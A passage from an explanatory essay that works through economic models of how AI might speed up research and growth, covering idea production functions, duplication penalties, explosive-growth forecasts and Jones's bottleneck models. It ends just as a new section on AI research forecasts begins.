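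This affects whether a company should use its chips to run more copies or faster ones. In Dean's example, the cheap arrangement runs 440 times as many copies, while the fast one runs each copy 30 times as fast. With λ = 0.75, the cheap arrangement produces about 3.2 times as much progress, even if progress rises in full proportion to speed. The fast one does better only if λ is below about 0.56. Trammell argues that a field can absorb only so much parallel effort, so λ may fall that low once there are hundreds of thousands of copies, but no one has measured it at that scale. Dean supposes that companies will roughly balance copies and speed during 2027, then shift towards speed as extra copies become less useful.

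AI researchers might also have a different λ from people. Solomonoff argued in an afterthought to his paper that multiplying a machine's capacity by *n* should raise its scientific output by much more than *n*. Two scientists have to communicate through slow speech, while the parts of one large machine can quickly access everything in each other. That would push λ above 1. But copies of a single model could duplicate each other's work more than people do, because they start with the same knowledge and habits and may all try the same idea first. A value of 0.75 for human researchers doesn't show which effect is stronger.

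### What a fast thinker can do during an experiment

Suppose a person spends a week planning an experiment that then takes a week to run. An AI system working at 57 times human speed would do the planning in about three hours. The full cycle would shrink from two weeks to just over one, so experiments would follow each other a little less than twice as fast. While each experiment runs, the system would have time for as much thinking as a person does in 57 weeks.

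Waiting does not have to waste computing power. Genewein and colleagues point out that a digital system can be halted for as long as necessary, so the operator can stop one copy, give its chips to another and resume the first when the result comes in. The copy could also work on other projects while it waits, but to stay busy it would need 58 projects in rotation and room to run about 57 experiments at once.

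AI research has little room for more experiments, because they run on chips too. Dean projects that in late 2027 the leading company will use 35% of its computing power for experiments and only 6% to run the AI systems that do its research. He doesn't expect the 6% to rise, since the company would already have plenty of AI researchers and too little capacity to test their ideas.

The spare thinking can instead go into choosing better experiments. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* presents this as the scenario's reply to sceptics, on the grounds that smarter researchers get more out of the same computing power. The sceptics answer that finding more efficient methods also takes experiments. Both claims can be true, and how much the thinking helps depends on what the researchers already know. If one candidate in 20 works and they test candidates in random order, one a week, a success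 takes 20 weeks on average. If a year of studying old results can raise the odds to one in five, a success takes an average of five weeks of testing, even though each experiment still takes a week.

Simulation can replace some trials, as imagination does in Vinge's comparison with natural selection, but only where people know the underlying laws well enough to trust the results. Where neither old data nor simulation is enough to identify good candidates, designing more informative tests can still save time. For example, finding the one good candidate among 16 takes up to 15 weeks if each weekly test covers one candidate, but only four weeks if each test can rule out half of those that remain.

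## The whole economy: a century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the idea production function to technology as a whole. It concludes that AI would probably bring a century of progress in less than a decade, starting soon after human parity, the point at which AI systems together can do as much cognitive research as all human researchers. To illustrate the scale, the paper compresses the century after 1925 into ten years, so that the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and people walk on the moon by mid-1929.

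### How fast AI research effort grows

In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. If developers used both gains to run more copies, the number of copies would grow 25-fold a year. This leaves out gains from making each copy smarter and from improving a model after its main training. The latter might raise the figure to 75-fold.

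Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so the paper describes AI effort as growing 600 times faster (2,400% against 4%). Doubling times are a better guide to how these growth rates affect the equation's results. AI effort, growing 25-fold a year, doubles every 2.6 months, while human effort takes 18 years to double, about 80 times as long.

For the decade after human parity, the paper offers two scenarios:

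| Yearly growth after human parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train the best models | none | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over the decade | about 10 million-fold | about 100 trillion-fold |

In the conservative scenario, limits on electric power have stopped training runs from getting larger, and AI does not set off a self-sustaining loop of better software. The scenario still assumes ten more years of exponential growth after parity. The rise in this scenario is ten-billion-fold in the paper's closing argument, but ten-million-fold in its table and model.

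### Solving the equation

A century of progress is again the 3.5-fold improvement of the steady baseline, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. If research effort grows at a constant continuous rate *n* and technology starts at 1, the idea production function has an exact solution:

A(t)^β = 1 + β g (e^(λnt) − 1) / (λn)

where *g* is the initial growth rate of 1.25%. Fivefold yearly growth means *n* = ln 5, or 1.61. After ten years the right-hand side is about 4,340, so technology has improved 4,340^(1/2.4), or about 33-fold. At the baseline rate that would have taken about 280 years.

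The paper reports about a 50-fold increase and more than 300 baseline years. The difference probably comes from solving the equation in yearly steps. Using the research effort reached at the end of each year gives a 48.6-fold increase, or 313 baseline years, while using the effort at the start gives 29-fold, or 272 baseline years. The exact answer lies between them because effort grows throughout the year.

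Human research effort, growing at 4% a year, would take about 400 years to rise ten-million-fold. In the conservative scenario, AI effort grows that much in ten years but produces only 280 years' worth of progress at the baseline rate, because technology has so little time to catch up with each new level of effort. Each further tenfold rise in effort adds only about 58 baseline years. In the aggressive scenario, effort ends the decade ten million times higher than in the conservative one, but technology advances only about 660 baseline years instead of 280.

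We can also calculate how much effort a century of progress in a decade requires. If effort grows steadily, it has to multiply by 2.2 each year, or by about 2,700 over the decade. The paper's figure is 600 or more, partly because it assumes that effort first jumps 21.5-fold, which is enough to make progress ten times faster despite the duplication penalty. Effort then grows by 40% a year, for a total rise of about 620-fold. Solved exactly, that path gives only about 90 baseline years. Maintaining the tenfold pace takes growth of 49% a year after the jump, for a total rise of nearly 1,200-fold. The paper acknowledges that the jump brings research forward, and says that without it effort would have to double every year, but doubling gives only about 81 baseline years.

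With these corrections, the conclusion still holds within this model. In the conservative scenario, effort is thousands of times greater than the corrected requirement, and a century of progress takes about five and a half years. Even a rise equal to the square root of the projected one, about 3,100-fold, would just be enough. The paper also says that AI effort would still outgrow human effort if the trends slowed by a factor of 100, but this is a much weaker claim, because growth of 24% a year would bring only about 19 baseline years of progress in a decade.

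The exact size of the duplication penalty doesn't matter much either. If we keep the ratio λ/β at its historical value, the conservative scenario gives about 220 baseline years with λ = 0.5 and 310 with λ = 1. The figure falls below a century only when λ is less than about 0.27. The paper cites work by Jones and Williams suggesting that λ is above 0.5. It also cites Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers to falling average ability as more people enter research. Copies of an AI system would not have that problem, so their λ might be closer to 1.

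### Adding laboratories and experiments

So far the model treats research as pure thought. One of the paper's notes adds physical inputs by writing research effort as

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

where *C* is cognitive labour and *P* is physical labour and equipment. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. The 0.7 comes from American data in which labour makes up about 70% of spending on research and development (R&D). If cognitive labour grows fivefold a year and physical inputs do not grow at all, the decade brings about 170 baseline years. A century in a decade then requires cognitive labour to rise about 80,000-fold. The paper's main text allows only a tenfold margin for physical constraints, which takes its requirement to 10,000-fold, but the conservative scenario passes either test.

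However, an exponent of 0.7 is generous, because much research labour is not cognitive. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* classifies only 6 of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job as needing abstract reasoning alone. The others include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. If half of research labour were physical, the exponent on *C* would be 0.35, and the conservative scenario would bring only about 58 baseline years of progress. It would still bring a century of progress if the exponent were above about 0.49. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the right exponent could be higher or lower than 0.7, because AI could also replace some of what laboratories now spend on things other than labour.

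A Cobb-Douglas function also builds in the optimistic assumption that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. The models with strong bottlenecks in the next section drop that assumption.

Another note in the paper gives a more pessimistic version suggested by Trammell, who argues that a field can absorb only so much research effort at once. It makes the growth rate of technology proportional to ln S instead of S^0.75, with units chosen so that a small increase in effort today has the same effect under both formulas. A ten-million-fold rise in effort then raises growth only 13-fold, from 1.5% to about 20% a year, before accounting for rising difficulty.

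Technology reaches 20% annual growth, more than ten times the initial rate, only at the end of the decade. Growth over the ten years averages about seven times the initial rate, which gives 70 baseline years of progress. Including rising difficulty, at β = 2.4, lowers the total to 38. The paper concedes that in this version "the case no longer seems clear".

| Model | Baseline years in a decade, conservative | Aggressive |
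|---|---|---|
| Thinking only | 280 | 660 |
| Fixed physical inputs, exponent on thinking 0.7 | 170 | 430 |
| Fixed physical inputs, exponent on thinking 0.35 | 58 | 170 |
| Logarithmic, without rising difficulty | 70 | 130 |
| Logarithmic, with rising difficulty | 38 | 53 |

The result therefore depends much more on the form of the equation than on how fast AI effort grows. Historical data are of little help in choosing the form, because American effort has risen only twentyfold since the 1930s, far less than the ten-million-fold rise in question.

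### The replies on experiments and capital

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, equipment and trials would slow progress, but give several reasons for still expecting a century of progress in a decade. One, mentioned earlier, is that fast fields can raise the average while slow ones lag. But they acknowledge in a note that a field whose costs fall quickly may shrink as a share of the economy, and its progress then counts for less in total productivity. The argument about averages also doesn't help predict when a particular drug or reactor will arrive.

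The paper also argues that AI would make much better use of scarce equipment by choosing better experiments, reusing old data and running simulations. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human labour to this. The paper's best example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that has predicted more than 200 million protein structures. The paper estimates that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to match one year of AlphaFold's output. But AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had already spent decades determining, and it predicts only a protein's final shape. Many fields have no comparable stock of data. The Cobb-Douglas version also lets extra thought compensate for missing equipment, so adding better experimental design to its 170 years would count it twice.

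Companies and governments would have strong reasons to build more laboratories. People could move into running experiments under AI direction, and robots could later take over. This could make a large difference, because the table above assumes that physical inputs don't grow. In the row with an exponent of 0.35, physical inputs would have to grow by about 42% a year to restore a century of progress in a decade. Whether construction could go that fast depends more on industry than on research.

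Finally, the paper argues that AI researchers would have abilities that people lack. They could become expert in many fields at once, or work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes. If so, AI research effort would grow even faster than the scenarios assume. This would add a good deal of progress in the power-law version but much less in the logarithmic one, where even the aggressive scenario brings only 53 baseline years.

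MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. The calculations support a more conditional claim, that it is likely if AI effort grows roughly as fast as the two authors expect and extra researchers stay useful at numbers far beyond any yet tried.

### When output can buy more workers

The model above assumes a growth rate for AI research effort. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, considers a wider loop in which the economy funds that growth. He defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times today's rate. At 30%, output doubles every 2.6 years.

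Davidson argues that AI could restore Kremer's loop between population and technology, which he thinks broke around 1880. If AI systems could replace workers, the economy could again turn output into more workers, now by building more AI systems.

Economists expect such a loop to accelerate because ideas, unlike machines, can be used everywhere at once. A second factory with as many workers and machines as the first doubles output using the same designs. If the designs also improve, output more than doubles.

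Suppose each dollar's worth of machines, including the AI systems that operate them, produces 40 cents of output a year, and the owners reinvest half. Ignoring wear and tear, the stock of machines grows by 20% a year. If a better technology doubles the output per machine, the stock grows by 40% a year. In today's economy, the same improvement would raise output but not permanently raise its growth rate, because extra machines are of little use without people to operate them.

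Among the many objections Davidson considers is that growth of 30% would be far outside anything yet seen. He replies that the 3% growth of 1900 was also far outside the norm when compared with the 0.3% growth of 1400. William Nordhaus looked for early signs of an AI-driven take-off in American economic data. Five of his seven tests showed no movement towards one, and the other two showed movement so slow that a take-off would not come until about 2100. Davidson takes this as evidence against explosive growth before 2040, but not as much evidence about the second half of the century. He also accepts that one essential task AI could not do might hold back the whole economy, though he puts the chance that some bottleneck keeps growth below 30% at less than one half.

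Davidson gave the AI needed for explosive growth a probability of more than 30% by 2100, and explosive growth a probability of more than one third if that AI arrived. Multiplying these gives a lower bound of about 10% for explosive growth, and elsewhere in the report he puts his own estimate at about 30%. In the survey of growth experts he cites, every respondent thought it at least 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. The survey had no questions about advanced AI, so the answers reflect the experts' default expectations more than their views on Davidson's argument.

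Explosive growth in Davidson's sense also differs from a speed-up multiplier of 10. In the example above, output grows by 20% a year before anyone improves the technology.

### Broad automation or research

Epoch AI argues that accumulating machines and automating ordinary work would add more to growth than research would. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. More capital per worker accounted for around half of this, and total factor productivity (TFP) for about 0.8 percentage points. R&D by private firms contributed 0.2 points. Publicly funded R&D and spillovers to other firms bring the total to about 0.4 points, or a fifth of productivity growth. The rest of TFP growth came from sources such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

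The American economy also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. A 1% rise in all labour raises output by about 0.6%. Epoch AI estimates that a 1% rise in R&D raises it by about a fifth as much. Even if all TFP growth came from R&D, as Bloom and colleagues assume in their estimates, the effect would be about 0.3%, or half that of labour.

This affects the estimate of a century of progress in a decade because MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute the whole 1.25% baseline to research. If half of it comes from other sources that continue at their usual pace, the conservative scenario produces about 145 baseline years of productivity growth instead of 280. If physical inputs are also fixed, with the exponent of 0.7, it produces about 90. But the other sources would probably speed up if AI spread through the economy, as Epoch AI expects.

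Epoch AI also doubts that research would be automated first. Researchers need to operate equipment, coordinate with colleagues and carry out long projects. An AI system able to do all that could already do many jobs that are more routine. Epoch AI therefore expects waves of automation in ordinary work before science speeds up greatly. Even after that, it expects AI to help science mainly by building the infrastructure that experiments need.

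*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply to the argument, gives reasons why AI research might be automated early. AI researchers are expensive to employ, so replacing them pays even if the first AI workers cost a lot to run. Mistakes do little harm in AI research because one excellent idea can be worth more than many failures. Companies also know the work well and face little regulation in automating it. The reply adds that research on chips, weapons and cyber operations could matter greatly to governments even if it contributed little to growth.

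The two sides are partly answering different questions. Research can contribute little to economic growth and still matter for inventing something new, since automating ordinary office work will not design a fusion reactor. Epoch AI agrees that a technology that fully automated R&D and nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Epoch AI's argument is strongest for the physical side of research, where automated construction and manufacturing could relax the limits that kept several rows of the table under a century of progress.

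Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives a lower estimate, based on a model of how many tasks AI takes over and how well those tasks substitute for others. In its forecast, AI adds 3 to 9 percentage points to yearly growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. It also notes that earlier technologies spread slowly. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a source of power in the American economy until 1920.

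### Ten thousand years of progress by 2050

Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, made a much larger claim in an October 2025 interview with Wiblin. She saw a "pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 would be as different from today's as today's is from the world of hunter-gatherers, which she described as 10,000 years of progress instead of 25. Her scenario depends on AI and robots eventually doing everything needed to make more AI and robots, as in Davidson's loop.

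Dividing 10,000 by 25 gives a multiplier of 400, but this overstates the speedup relative to today's pace, because progress was extremely slow for most of the past 10,000 years. Cotra suggests growth of perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, compared with about 2% in the leading economies today. If output per person has risen a hundredfold since the time of the hunter-gatherers, the same rise would take about 230 years at 2% a year. Achieving it by 2050 would need an average multiplier of about 9. By this measure, Cotra's claim is similar to the 280 baseline years of progress in the conservative scenario, though spread over a longer period.

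The hundredfold figure is only an illustration, and no single number can capture the change. It measures how much larger one economy is than another, but very little of what people can newly do. For example, a hunter-gatherer could not have bought antibiotics or a telephone call at any price.

### Why GDP is a weak proxy for technology

Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up what people buy, valued at market prices and adjusted for inflation. When a technology makes something very cheap, its share of the total usually falls. A reader's comment on Wiblin's interview gives the example of AI-generated video, which people now produce in enormous quantities but which adds little to GDP because it costs almost nothing. Inference Magazine notes that agriculture was once most of the economy and is now less than 1% of American GDP, because machines made food so cheap to produce.

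The effect can hide a huge improvement in one technology from a forecaster who looks only at GDP. Suppose an economy divides its workers equally between two goods, which people always consume in equal amounts. If productivity rises a hundredfold in one industry and stays the same in the other, almost all the workers move to the second industry, and total output only about doubles.

GDP can also overstate technological progress. An economy that builds ten times as many copies of an existing factory produces far more without inventing anything. Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to remove this effect, but it also rises when management improves or old methods spread.

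Official statistics can also miss part of what a new industry produces. In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they understated American GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they missed value from companies that design chips but don't make them, mainly Nvidia. That is large compared with growth of 2% a year, but tiny compared with the 30% in Davidson's definition.

For these reasons, MacAskill and Moorhouse prefer physical quantities such as factories and infrastructure when they discuss industrial growth. The commenter on Wiblin's interview suggests energy use, and thinks economists would accept a thousandfold rise in energy use much more readily than a thousandfold rise in measured GDP. Physical measures avoid the problem of prices, but they can understate advances such as a cure for a disease, which may use hardly any energy and need only one small factory.

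The 280 baseline years are also an average over the whole economy. The equation does not determine how much of the AI research effort goes to medicine or to advertising, or how many of a field's experiments have to be done one after another.

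## How bottlenecks in research limit the speed-up

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, drops the Cobb-Douglas assumption that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. In his model, a laboratory with a fixed budget must complete many tasks. People do some of them and machines do the rest, and the laboratory divides its money between the two to make the fastest progress. Machines include both AI and equipment such as microscopes and centrifuges.

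How much AI speeds up research depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the tasks depend on one another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the first two in a similar way for AI research. A laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets more of it done per dollar than a person would. If an AI system can plan experiments for a tenth of what a chemist costs but can't run them, the laboratory uses it for planning and pays people to run the experiments.

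The parameter θ (theta) measures how strongly the tasks depend on one another:

research output = (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

where *r* is how much of each task the laboratory gets done. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, and the laboratory becomes able to do 100 times as much of one of them. If θ = 1, the formula is an ordinary average, and output rises 50.5 times. If θ = 0, it is a geometric mean, and output rises 10 times. If θ = −1, it is a harmonic mean, and output rises only 1.98 times. Jones assumes that θ is negative, in which case output stays finite even if machines become infinitely good at some of the tasks.

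### Where the ceilings come from

Jones's main example uses θ = −1 and assumes machines account for one third of R&D spending, roughly the non-labour share in official statistics. If machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast.

This figure is the product of two gains. When θ = −1 and the laboratory has divided its budget in the best way, each group of tasks causes a share of the delay equal to its share of spending. Machine tasks cause a third of the delay, so removing it makes progress 1.5 times as fast, as in Amdahl's law. If the laboratory then spends the third of its budget that went to machines on people instead, they can do 1.5 times as much. Together, the two gains make progress 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

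AI won't do everything that machines do now, since a laboratory still needs its particle accelerator and its buildings. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, improving it removes one sixth of what slows progress. The speed-up is then at most (6/5)², or 1.44 times.

The ceiling rises much further if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. Let *s* be the machine share of spending and *h* the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do. With infinitely good machines,

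ceiling = 1 / (h (1 − s))^k, where k = 1 − 1/θ

For θ = −1, *k* is 2. If AI takes over 25% of human tasks, *h* is 0.75, so h(1 − s) is one half and the ceiling is 4. If it takes over 90%, h(1 − s) is one fifteenth and the ceiling is 225.

Automating the last tasks raises the ceiling on the speed-up most, because each halving of the tasks left to humans quadruples it. When AI takes over the first 25% of tasks, the ceiling rises from 2.25 to 4, but going from 90% to 95% raises it from 225 to 900. By then the few remaining tasks cause all the delay, and the laboratory can spend its whole budget on them.

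One of the two generous assumptions behind the figure of 225 is that all the machines become infinitely good, including the accelerators and centrifuges. If half of the machine tasks don't improve at all, the ceiling with 90% of human tasks automated falls from 225 to about 18, and it would be only 36 even if AI took over every human task.

The other assumption is that money and people can move freely to the remaining tasks. Jones treats researchers as equally productive at everything and assumes that wages stay fixed. Moving the budget contributes a factor of 15 to the ceiling of 225. But a theorist with no theory left to do may not be good at repairing a cooling system, and until the laboratory can retrain or hire people, the ceiling is closer to 15.

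Jones defines "transformative AI" as AI that makes progress ten times as fast. In his main example, AI cannot do this until it takes over about 53% of the research tasks humans now do, however good it is at them. Past that point, the more tasks AI takes over, the less productive the machines have to be. Assuming machines do half of all research tasks today, they would have to become about 116 times as productive if AI took over 60% of the human tasks, 11 times if it took over 80%, and 4.4 times if it took over all of them.

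Jones applies this to Dario Amodei's idea of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Under these assumptions, if more than about half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer, even millions of such geniuses would not bring a tenfold speed-up.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

The ceilings are very sensitive to θ. In the table, machines again account for a third of spending and become infinitely good at the tasks listed.

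| Tasks that the machines do | θ = −0.5 | θ = −1 | θ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 1.73 | 1.44 | 1.31 |
| All of today's machine tasks | 3.38 | 2.25 | 1.84 |
| Those and 25% of human tasks | 8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Those and 50% of human tasks | 27 | 9 | 5.2 |
| Those and 90% of human tasks | 3,375 | 225 | 58 |

A tenfold speed-up is possible only after AI takes over about 30% of human tasks in the first column and 68% in the last. The value of θ therefore matters most for forecasts in which AI does nearly all of the research, and much less for those in which AI only improves at what machines already do.

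The most direct evidence comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Jones reports that θ was negative in every field, with a median of about −1. But the estimates came from differences among the people doing the research, and how much a weak colleague slows a team may be a poor guide to what happens when a machine becomes a million times better at one task.

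Jones also suggests some informal tests. If one serious mistake can ruin a whole project, θ cannot be above zero. An average score on a benchmark is therefore a poor measure of usefulness for such work, because a rocket with nine good parts and one that explodes still fails. Another test is whether progress accelerated sharply when machines became vastly better at an important task. Jones's computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but our understanding of economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. The economist Bronwyn Hall makes a similar point about particle physics, where computing transformed key tasks but people still do a large share of the work.

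These examples rule out values of θ near 1, but we can't tell from them whether θ is −0.5 or −2. Research also became harder over the same decades, so computers may have helped more than we would infer from the record of progress.

Economists have better data on the production of goods. They usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − θ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. A θ of −1 corresponds to σ = 0.5. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites estimates for capital and labour of about 0.3 to 0.7. It treats these as upper limits for σ between tasks, because the estimates also reflect firms switching tasks from people to machines. The paper uses 0.3, which corresponds to a θ of about −2.3.

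They also point to what American businesses spend on computers. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, we would expect that share to have risen as computing became cheaper. This supports a negative θ for business as a whole, though research might differ.

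### The first jump and the lasting gain

Jones's ceilings are the most that progress can speed up at the moment AI improves. They are calculated with the level of technology held fixed, so they leave out the rising difficulty of further advances, which brings the growth rate back down after a one-off jump.

We can estimate this effect using the steady baseline of 1.25% a year. Suppose AI suddenly makes research four times as productive and then stops improving, while research effort keeps growing at its usual 4% a year. The first ten years bring 29 baseline years of progress instead of 40. Growth keeps falling towards 1.25%, and technology never gets more than about 46 years ahead of the baseline.

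Achieving a century of progress in a decade would require an initial jump of about 55-fold. With θ = −1 and a machine share of one third, this would take infinitely good machines and AI doing about 80% of today's human tasks.

The same problem affects a more modest scenario. Jones points out that raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, a speed-up of 1.44, would make people about 50 times as rich in 150 years. A single 1.44-fold jump in research productivity could not achieve this, because on the steady baseline it would put technology at most 12 years ahead. AI would have to keep improving for the growth rate to stay at 2.6%.

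### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones expects a "double bottleneck", with bottlenecks both within fields and between them. Living much longer, for example, requires progress against cancer, heart disease, dementia and many other conditions, so curing only one of them has a limited effect. This weakens MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that fast fields can make up for slow ones, because they treat progress in different fields as additive.

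Charles Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the production of goods, and call the tasks that hold back total output "weak links". If AI became infinitely productive at cognitive tasks that account for a third of American output, total output would rise to 1.5 times its current level with σ = 0.5. This is less than Benjamin Jones's 2.25 because their calculation doesn't include moving the freed workers and machines to other tasks. With their preferred σ of 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth.

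History also suggests that the range of tasks automated matters more than how well machines do any fixed set of them. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, their total factor productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023, even with the same improvements in machines. No official statistics record which tasks firms automated each year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call this a "heroic measurement", and their results are still preliminary.

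One growth forecast simulates an economy that gradually automates both production and research. If automation follows the past pattern of American business, growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than under constant growth. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the simulation then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

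The large difference comes from a feedback loop in which higher output funds more research, which raises output again. A 1% increase in total output eventually raises output per person by 0.95% in the first simulation and by 2.06% in the second. Each round of the loop is smaller than the last if this figure is below 1%, and larger if it is above 1%.

But 0.95% is very close to the dividing line. With the population growing by 1% a year, the model's formula implies that even the slower economy would eventually approach growth of about 19% a year. So in the slower simulation, weak links mostly delay rapid growth. They would prevent it permanently only if some tasks could never be automated, and even that would barely change the simulation's first 75 years.

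An earlier model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) reached a similar conclusion. As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, bottlenecks may limit growth while people still do some essential tasks, but growth can become explosive if AI fully automates both production and research. The earlier model assumed that machines never get better at the tasks they do, so it left out one of the main sources of growth in the newer work.

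Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers what happens after artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes it possible to do all useful work with enough computing power. He divides work into bottleneck tasks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary tasks, such as hospitality or the arts, which don't have to. As computing power grows, the bottleneck tasks that still depend on people become more valuable, until even those that take an enormous amount of computing are worth automating. People may keep doing some supplementary work, but this doesn't hold back growth.

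In this economy, technology's growth rate equals the growth rate of computing power divided by β. If β is 3.1, the value when there is no duplication penalty, computing power growing by about 40% a year would keep technology growing at roughly ten times its steady baseline rate. Unlike the speed-up from a one-off jump in research productivity, this one would last as long as computing power kept growing at that pace.

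Restrepo finds no explosive growth, partly because he sets the growth rate of computing power in advance. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a richer economy can build more machines, which makes explosive growth possible. Restrepo also assumes that computing systems can control machines for physical work. His model therefore describes where an economy might end up once AI can run the laboratories and factories, but does not estimate when that might happen.

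### Adoption and testing in the real world

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that progress depends heavily on what happens outside the laboratory. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises their argument, researchers invent a method and companies turn it into products. People and firms adopt the products, and then organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them. What people learn from using one generation of technology helps researchers develop the next.

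Narayanan's slides on the argument list limits on speed at every stage. Researchers crowd into the same ideas, products have to become reliable as well as capable, users have to learn what to do with them, and companies and governments have to change their rules. He compares AI with the electrification of factories and expects AI's transformative effects to take decades.

Slow adoption can delay the benefits of an invention without delaying the next invention. It reduces the multiplier for research only when researchers need to learn from how people use the technology. Suppose engineers take one year to redesign a machine and then need three years of customers' experience to find its faults. If AI made the redesign instant, each generation would take three years instead of four, so progress would be only 1.33 times as fast.

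Running more tests at once could shorten some of these delays. A thousand machines running for a month accumulate about as much operating time as 28 machines running for three years. That would reveal rare faults sooner, but it wouldn't show how a part wears over three years. Mathematicians can often check a proof without waiting for anyone to use it, so such delays limit them much less.

### Automating the bottlenecks

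The main reply to all these models is that AI may soon take over the remaining human tasks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research helps the others and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result in the model if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

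In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones doubts that the large gains will come so soon. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He thinks growth will speed up greatly only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links like these. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects the speed-up much earlier and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. According to that post, the fastest scenario Jones and Tonetti consider has growth of 13%.

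The forecasters all accept that bottlenecks matter while people still do some of the work. They disagree about how quickly AI will take over the last tasks, and the evidence on that is weak. Earlier machines had to be redesigned for each new kind of work, so AI may spread between tasks much faster than they did. But forecasters who rely on trends in what AI can do on a computer can learn little from them about when it will be able to do physical work, such as repairing a vacuum pump.

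Like Epoch AI, Trammell and Korinek put more weight on automating production than on automating research. After reviewing growth models, they conclude that automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, while automating R&D alone might not be.

### Getting more from each experiment

AI can also help with a bottleneck that it can't automate. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews models in which AI ranks possible molecules, materials or designs before anyone pays to test them. In Benjamin Jones's model, this makes testing more productive. If testing is the only task still holding research back, halving the number of tests needed for each success doubles the ceiling on the speed-up, for example from 4 to 8, even though each test takes as long and costs as much as before.

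The gains depend on how well AI can tell good candidates from bad ones. Studies of drug companies in the review found that AI helped most with moderately novel drugs, and at firms with enough expertise to recognise false leads. Another study found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. Scientists who adopt AI early may already be more productive, so the difference in output isn't a reliable measure of how much AI helped. The narrower range of topics would be a problem if many laboratories tested similar ideas.

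Bazzichi and colleagues also describe how competition could push research towards smaller improvements. AI makes it easier to combine ideas in ambitious ways, but it helps rivals replace a new product sooner. Beyond a certain level of automation, firms in their model may prefer easier and less radical projects. Overall progress can still speed up because inventions become more frequent, though in their simulation it can also slow down.

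### What present spending leaves out

Benjamin Jones's ceilings depend on how laboratories spend their money today, which may be a poor guide to what AI could do. Budgets cover only current methods, so they leave out work that no laboratory attempts because it would take too many people, such as checking a new result against every earlier experiment in a field. If AI made such work possible, researchers might choose entirely different projects, and current spending shares would not predict the gain.

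Weak-link models have trouble representing inventions that add new tasks. When every task is essential, adding one can easily lower output, because it adds another possible bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat inventions as better ways of doing old tasks. They also tried a version in which new kinds of goods bring new tasks. It gave many of the same predictions, but they left a full treatment for later work.

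New tasks can also worsen the bottlenecks. Hall observes that better research tools often create new work for people, which would keep the human share high even as AI takes over what researchers do now. Jones suggests measuring this in each field by listing the tasks, comparing what people and AI achieve per dollar on each, and varying the inputs in experiments to estimate θ. He expects very different results for pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, and particle physics, where much of it is running experiments.

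## AI research: forecasts of how far AI speeds it up

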